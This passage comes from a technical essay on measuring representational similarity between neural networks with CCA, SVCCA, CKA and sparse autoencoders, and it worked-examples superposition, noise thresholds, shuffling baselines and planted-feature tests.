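Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extract visual concepts from one image classifier and use regression on all the neurons of another to predict how strongly each concept is present. This doesn't require a matching latent in the second network. In their illustration, the second network predicts a "sky background" concept well and a "bluejay tail" concept badly, a difference that a single CKA or CCA score would hide. They also predict each concept from its own network's neurons to see how well the regression can do at best.

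Another option is to train one set of latents on several models at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this with four language models from different families. The activations of a shared latent correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents trained separately and then matched, even when each model chose its active latents alone. But the training rewards agreement between the models, so part of the increase comes from the training objective itself. Joint training can also understate how much models share. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the usual sparsity penalty in crosscoders, an earlier kind of joint dictionary, can make shared features look specific to one model.

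In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues combine matching with SVCCA. They first pair latents by correlation, then drop duplicates and any pairs that respond to punctuation or share no top tokens. This typically leaves about 20% of the pairs. They then apply SVCCA to the latents' directions, with one row per pair instead of one per input. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

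The 0.70 seems to describe only a single direction. Two unrelated components correlate by chance at about 0.8/√n over n rows, which is 0.16 for 24 rows and 0.05 for 228. Lan and colleagues got average scores of 0.15 and 0.05 when they shuffled groups of 24 and 228 latents. Keeping even two components from each side would have clearly raised the chance score for the smaller group, so their SVCCA probably kept only one. If so, a high score means that the matched latents line up along the main axis of each space, but the other axes could still be unrelated.

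Their other results also call for caution. Removing duplicate matches raised the score for one pair of Pythia layers from 0.03 to 0.35. Scores against SAEs trained on a model with random weights were very low, as they should be. But two SAEs trained on the same small Pythia model with different seeds scored only 0.38 on average for the same layer, so differences between the SAEs can also lower the score.

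### How superposition lowers the true correlations

More probe inputs make the sample correlations more accurate but don't remove interference. If two networks store features along different sets of overlapping directions, a readout of one shared feature picks up a different mixture of other features in each network. These differing mixtures act as private variance and lower the population correlation.

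Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate the effect on CKA. Suppose two networks encode exactly the same F features, uncorrelated and with equal variance, and each network mixes them into p neurons with its own random weights. With unlimited inputs, the CKA between them is about

$$\frac{p}{p+F}.$$

With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, this is 0.11, although the networks have every feature in common.

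CCA does no better. Its population correlations are now the cosines of the angles between two random p-dimensional subspaces of an F-dimensional space. Two unrelated layers recorded on F inputs have the same geometry, so the earlier noise formulas apply with F in place of n. For 512 neurons and 4,096 features, the mean squared correlation is 0.125 and the largest correlation is 0.66. Two networks with identical features therefore have the same correlations on unlimited inputs as two unrelated networks have on 4,096 inputs.

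Superposition can also give a pair of networks that shares fewer features a higher CKA than a pair that shares more. If two networks each have F features and share a fraction u of them, Liu and colleagues' derivation gives a CKA of about u times the expression above. Two 2,048-neuron networks that share half of their 4,096 features score 0.17, while the 512-neuron pair that shares all 4,096 scores 0.11. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

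The features are still recoverable if few of them are active at once, because a nonlinear method can use that sparsity. In simulations where Liu and colleagues knew the true features, SAEs trained only on the neurons' activity restored much of the lost similarity. Their test on real image models is less convincing. They trained one SAE on each pair of models and rewarded it for reconstructing each model's activations from the other's. Given that training, it is unsurprising that the SAE's latents usually predicted the second model better than the first model's neurons did.

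In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained a separate SAE for each network, which is a fairer test. They began with toy networks that compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Matching latents instead of neurons greatly raised the similarity in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it in those with 8, where the two networks had few features in common. In pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds, matching latents raised the similarity in deep layers but lowered it in an intermediate layer of ResNet50.

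These scores match units roughly one to one, which puts neurons at a disadvantage they don't have under CCA. Linear regression is closer to CCA because it can mix neurons freely. With regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because both SAEs add errors. So SAEs can reveal shared features that are hard to see in raw activations, but they can also hide some.

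### A rare feature

Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on 0.1% of inputs, and its readout in each network also contains interference with variance 0.01. About 5,000 other equally rare features would cause that much interference if their directions in a 512-neuron layer were random.

The feature's own variance is about 0.001, a tenth of the interference. By the earlier conversion from signal-to-noise ratio to correlation, if the interference in the two networks is unrelated,

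$$\rho = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 0.09, \qquad \rho^2 \approx 0.008.$$

With 512 neurons on each side, the threshold formula then requires roughly 62,000 inputs before CCA can detect the feature.

This number is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes Gaussian data and a feature this sparse fits that assumption poorly. The feature would fire only about 62 times in 62,000 inputs, so the sample correlation depends a lot on exactly how many times it fires. The interference comes from other rare features, so it isn't quite Gaussian either. If the networks also share many of those other features, the theorem's assumption that they share only a few directions is wrong as well.

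The same feature is easy to find with a threshold. When it fires, its readout jumps by ten standard deviations of the interference. If we subtract 0.5 from each readout and set negative values to zero, as an SAE's ReLU can do, almost all the interference disappears. For Gaussian interference, the correlation between the two networks' readouts rises from 0.09 to 0.96. CCA can't apply a threshold because it only uses weighted sums.

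No score can detect a feature that never fires on the probe inputs. A feature that fires on one input in 1,000 would fire twice on average in a sample of 2,000, and about one time in seven it wouldn't fire at all. Small samples also make shared features look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues counted a latent as used by a model if it fired on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the latents that only one model seemed to use in 20,000 tokens, only 22% still belonged to one model when the sample grew to 100,000 tokens, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the cutoff in every model. Of the latents that all four models used in the smaller sample, 92% were still used by all four in the larger one.

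### Choosing the direction in advance

A researcher who already has a candidate readout in each network can skip CCA's search. For a named concept, such as whether a text is about medicine, the readouts can come from linear probes trained on separate labelled data.

With 2,000 inputs, the standard error is 1/√2000, or 0.022, so a correlation of 0.2 between the two readouts is about nine standard errors from zero. CCA would need about 13,000 inputs to detect a direction with ρ = 0.2 in two 512-neuron layers. Fixing the readout in only one network, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do with their concepts, gives part of the benefit. The table shows the smallest correlation each approach can detect with 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs. The first two rows use a cutoff of three standard errors above chance, and the last row is CCA's recovery threshold.

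| Readouts chosen in advance | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.07 |
| One | 0.24 |
| Neither (CCA) | 0.59 |

Testing many concepts reduces sensitivity only a little. With 10,000 concepts, a strict correction for multiple tests raises the threshold to about 4.6 standard errors, or a correlation of 0.10. The method also helps with the rare feature above if good readouts are available. On 5,000 inputs, that feature's correlation of 0.09 would be about six standard errors from zero, even though only about five of the inputs would contain the feature.

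A clear correlation doesn't prove that the networks share the named concept. Probes trained on the same labelled texts may both pick up something that often accompanies the concept, such as the vocabulary of medical websites. Ognev and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched their shared latents for 13 families of concepts known from earlier research. They tested each with eight matched pairs of texts, required the right response in all four models, and then checked which other texts activated the latent most. Most candidates failed, some because they followed a related topic instead of the concept, and they present six that passed.

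Imperfect probes can also hide a shared feature, since errors in either readout lower the correlation. The main limitation, though, is that the method finds only features that someone thought to test. SAEs can help find others, but they often miss rare features, which are also the ones CCA is most likely to miss.

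## What a low score allows one to conclude

Most published comparisons still report one score for a whole layer. The threshold theorem of Bao and colleagues helps interpret such a score only if real activations roughly meet its conditions: few shared directions, independent inputs and Gaussian activations. Real activations violate all three to some degree, and the violations don't all bias the conclusion in the same direction. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

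### Many shared directions

Two networks that process the same images probably share more than a handful of directions. Suppose two layers of 4,096 neurons, recorded on 1,000,000 inputs, have a true correlation of 0.05 in every direction. The threshold at this size is 0.064, so under the theorem no outliers should appear. But together the weak correlations raise the top sample correlation to about 0.154, well above the 0.128 that unrelated layers produce. Someone who mistook this for a single outlier and applied the usual correction would report a true correlation of 0.12, more than twice the real one. The weak correlations also make individual features harder to detect, since a feature now needs a true correlation of about 0.098, rather than 0.064, to be distinguishable from the rest.

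Perfectly shared directions have the opposite effect, because they take up dimensions in both layers and leave less room for chance agreement among the remaining directions. With 20,000 inputs, if the layers shared 2,048 of their 4,096 directions perfectly, the threshold for the rest would fall from 0.51 to 0.36.

A shared background can therefore create outliers that don't correspond to any single strong feature, but it can't make a strong feature look like pure noise. For independent Gaussian inputs, a classical theorem shows that raising one true correlation never makes the top sample correlation less likely to pass a given cutoff. So if the top sample correlation is no higher than noise alone would give, no direction is likely to be clearly above the threshold, however strongly the other directions are correlated.

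Bykhovskaya and Gorin have a version of the correction that allows for such a background. The shared feature itself must vary independently from input to input, with roughly Gaussian moments, and must be independent of everything else in the two layers. The rest of one layer may depend on the rest of the other in any way. Instead of assuming that the remaining correlations follow Wachter's curve, the method uses the observed ones. For layers of equal width, let λ be the outlying squared sample correlation and λ₂, λ₃ and so on the ones below it. Then

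$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\lambda}\;\frac{1-2c-(1-\lambda)G}{1-c-c\lambda-\lambda(1-\lambda)G}, \qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{k\ge 2}\frac{1}{\lambda-\lambda_k}.$$

The outlier still has to be well separated from the others, because otherwise nothing distinguishes the feature from the background.

### Uneven variances, neighbouring tokens and rare features

The variance in a trained layer usually falls steeply from one principal component to the next. Whitening removes these differences, so Ma and Yang's threshold for full CCA doesn't depend on them. The only complication is neurons that never fire or that duplicate others, because they create directions with almost no variance. If the software drops these directions, p and q should be the numbers of directions it keeps.

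Text is a more serious problem. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and a style, so 20,000 tokens from a few hundred documents contain less information than 20,000 independent inputs. If the tokens came in pairs with identical activations, for example, the effective n would be 10,000. For two 4,096-neuron layers, this would raise the threshold from 0.51 to 0.83 and the top correlation between unrelated layers from 0.81 to 0.98. Anyone who used the token count in the formulas would mistake that 0.98 for a very strong shared feature. They would also overstate how much a result without outliers rules out.

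The theory covers only part of this. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's extension to arbitrary signals allows the shared signal to be correlated from one sample to the next, provided the noise isn't. Their formula above allows correlated noise, provided the signal is independent. They don't currently see a way to allow correlation in the signal and the noise at once, and text probably has both. The simplest remedy is to use one token per document, which is practical when documents are plentiful.

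When Gröger and colleagues repeated their simulations of unrelated layers with heavy-tailed noise (t-distributed, with 3 degrees of freedom), the scores were on average about as inflated as with Gaussian noise. A bigger worry is a single input with enormous activations in both networks, which can produce a sample correlation near 1 by itself. Shuffling won't reveal this, because it pairs the extreme activations in one network with ordinary ones in the other, but repeating the analysis without the most influential inputs will.

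Rare features also have low true correlations, as in the earlier example where a clearly shared feature had a ρ of only 0.09. For these features, a result without outliers rules out strong linear agreement, but it does not rule out that the two networks share the feature.

### Choosing the inputs and measuring the noise

Researchers should choose the number of inputs, n, based on the weakest correlation, ρ, that matters to them. For two layers of width p, detection needs n above p(1 + 1/ρ²), but near that minimum the readouts are almost worthless. For weak features and n much larger than p, Pu and colleagues' formula for the squared overlap simplifies to about 1 − p/(nρ²). Twice the minimum therefore gives a squared overlap of about 0.5, and ten times the minimum gives about 0.9. For 4,096 neurons and ρ = 0.3, this means roughly 50,000 inputs to detect the feature and 455,000 to identify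 it reasonably well.

The next step is to shuffle the pairing of inputs and record the top correlation, to detect single strong features, and the sum of squared correlations, to detect many weak ones. Shuffling doesn't change either layer's covariance matrix, so whitening is needed only once.

For text, the shuffle should reassign whole documents, as Gröger and colleagues advise for grouped inputs. Each token then keeps its position, so if both networks encode position, that shared feature survives the shuffle and is counted as noise.

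An alternative is to shift one recording relative to the other. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, did this with the daily returns of eight carbon-intensive and four financial industries. Chance alone should have produced an estimated mutual information of 0.0660 nats (a unit of information), and the shifted data averaged 0.0653. After correction, the test gave a false alarm in 6.1% of time windows, close to the intended 5%. This is encouraging, but successive daily returns depend on one another far less than neighbouring tokens do.

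Rice also proves that, for independent Gaussian samples, the estimated mutual information, −½ Σ log(1 − r_i²), exceeds the true value on average by an amount that depends only on n, p and q. Subtracting this amount therefore removes the average error exactly, however much the layers share. Shuffling gives the noise level for layers that share nothing, so this correction is a better starting point for estimating the total amount shared, as long as n exceeds p + q.

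Many studies compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. The shuffled comparison must then repeat that search, applying the same shuffle to every layer before taking the maximum. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, correcting each pair of layers separately still left the maximum too high. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the joint procedure for all its similarity measures.

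Untrained networks that see the same inputs can also score above the shuffled level, so such a score doesn't prove that two trained networks learned anything in common. Supporting a claim about learned features requires untrained networks as a second baseline.

### From an outlier to a shared feature

For layers of equal width, the formula that converts an outlier into a true correlation has a simple form. If r is the outlying sample correlation and d₊ is the noise edge,

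$$\rho = \frac{r+\sqrt{r^2-d_+}}{2(1-c)}.$$

Bykhovskaya and Gorin applied the correction to 521 weekly returns of 80 cyclical and 80 non-cyclical stocks. Most of the squared correlations followed Wachter's curve, which they took as a sign that the model fitted. Three were clearly separated from the curve, at 0.89, 0.62 and 0.58. The corrected correlations were 0.92, 0.65 and 0.59, and the predicted angles between estimated and true readouts were 11°, 31° and 38°. All three outliers suggest that the two groups of stocks share something, but only the first readout is accurate enough to interpret with much confidence.

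The estimate of ρ is unstable when the sample correlation is close to the cutoff. With 4,096 neurons and 20,000 inputs, raising the sample correlation from 0.807 to 0.812 raises the estimate from 0.51 to 0.57. If an outlier only just passes the cutoff, it is better to report a range for ρ.

Held-out inputs provide a check that doesn't rely on the theorem. The researcher computes the readouts on one set of inputs and measures their correlation on another, using different documents if the inputs are text. For ρ = 0.6 at the same sizes, the correlation on new inputs is only 0.23. Readouts fitted to noise would average zero, and the standard error with 5,000 new inputs is 0.014, so a correlation of 0.23 is clearly distinguishable from noise.

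The held-out correlation also tests the model. Pu and colleagues show how to estimate the overlap from the outlier alone. If the model is right, the held-out correlation should be close to the estimated ρ multiplied by the overlaps on both sides. If the held-out correlation is much lower, a few extreme inputs or a correlated background may have produced the outlier.

### Planting a feature

When the analysis finds nothing, the researcher needs to know what it would have found. One way to measure this is to plant a feature in the real activations:

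1. Whiten both layers and choose a random direction in each.
2. Draw one random number per input and add it along both directions, with ρ/(1 − ρ) times the variance already there. The best readouts of the planted feature then have a correlation of about ρ.
3. Rerun the whole analysis, including any truncation or search over layers, and check whether it returns a readout that tracks the planted numbers.
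4. Repeat with new directions and other values of ρ.

The study's detection limit is the smallest ρ that the analysis detects in, say, 95% of trials. Unlike the theoretical threshold, this limit reflects the activations' actual tails and background correlations. It also reflects the dependence between tokens, but only if the planted numbers persist through a document as a real feature would.

The planted feature should resemble the features of interest, including in how rarely they fire. For SVCCA, it has to be added to the original activations with a realistic variance, because adding it after whitening would hide the risk that truncation removes it. It should also occupy a single direction. When Gröger and colleagues planted signals in random tables, signals that spanned five or ten directions remained detectable under more noise than signals that spanned one. A score that detects a ten-direction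 signal may therefore still miss a single feature.

### The same two layers with 20,000 and 1,000,000 inputs

Suppose two 4,096-neuron layers share only one feature, with ρ = 0.4, and a researcher who doesn't know this compares them on independent, roughly Gaussian inputs.

| | 20,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ρ | 0.51 | 0.064 |
| Top correlation from noise alone | 0.81 | 0.13 |
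| Top correlation for these layers | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Mean squared correlation from noise alone | 0.205 | 0.0041 |
| Mean squared correlation for these layers | 0.205 | 0.0041 |
| Squared overlap with the true readout | 0 | 0.98 |
| Correlation that the top-correlation test would rarely miss | 0.56 | 0.075 |

With 20,000 inputs, the feature leaves no visible trace. The top correlation is at its noise level, and the sum of squared correlations rises by less than half a standard deviation. The result is still informative, because under the model a feature with ρ = 0.56 would have passed the one-in-twenty cutoff about 98 times in 100. The sum also limits how many weaker features there can be. If it is at its noise average, the squared true correlations probably total less than 0.6, which rules out ten features at ρ = 0.4 but not one or two. A careful author could write:

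> We found no linear agreement between the layers beyond chance on 20,000 independent inputs. They are therefore unlikely to share a feature with a correlation above about 0.56, but they may share a few weaker ones.

With 1,000,000 inputs, the top correlation is far above the noise. The correction gives ρ = 0.40, and on new inputs the readouts correlate at 0.39. The mean squared correlation still barely moves. The author could write:

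> On 1,000,000 independent inputs, the layers share one linear feature with an estimated correlation of 0.40, and any other shared feature probably has a correlation below 0.08.

Real comparisons will rarely be this clean. For trained networks that see the same data, such as Gröger and colleagues' vision and language models, one should expect a low score and some shared features. The author then has to estimate how much the networks share and in which directions.

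### When more inputs are enough

Someone who works only with artificial networks could reasonably object that the threshold is a minor nuisance, because a million inputs is a modest number for many image and language models. CCA doesn't require storing the activations, since a program can add up the two covariance matrices and the cross-covariance matrix as it processes the inputs. Shuffling does require storing them, but a 4,096-neuron layer's activations on a million inputs take up only about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. In Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formulas, the threshold falls to zero and the estimated correlations and readouts converge to the true ones as n grows relative to both widths.

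The objection is right for any comparison where independent inputs are easy to obtain. In those cases, the theorem is a reason to use more inputs rather than to give up CCA. The objection is much weaker for brain recordings, rare kinds of input, and published scores that nobody can recompute.

With enough inputs, a low average also limits how many directions the two networks can strongly share. Suppose the mean squared correlation in a 4,096-neuron layer is 0.01 after subtracting the noise. The squared correlations then add up to about 41, so at most 50 directions can have a correlation of 0.9 or more. An author can fairly conclude that the networks strongly share only a small fraction of their directions, but not that they learned different features, because those 50 directions could include every feature that anyone has studied in either network.

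More probe inputs also can't raise a true correlation that superposition or noisy training data has lowered. In Umar and Laio's linear model, for example, one could use a million probe inputs to measure the reduced correlation very precisely and still not see that both networks were learning the same rule.
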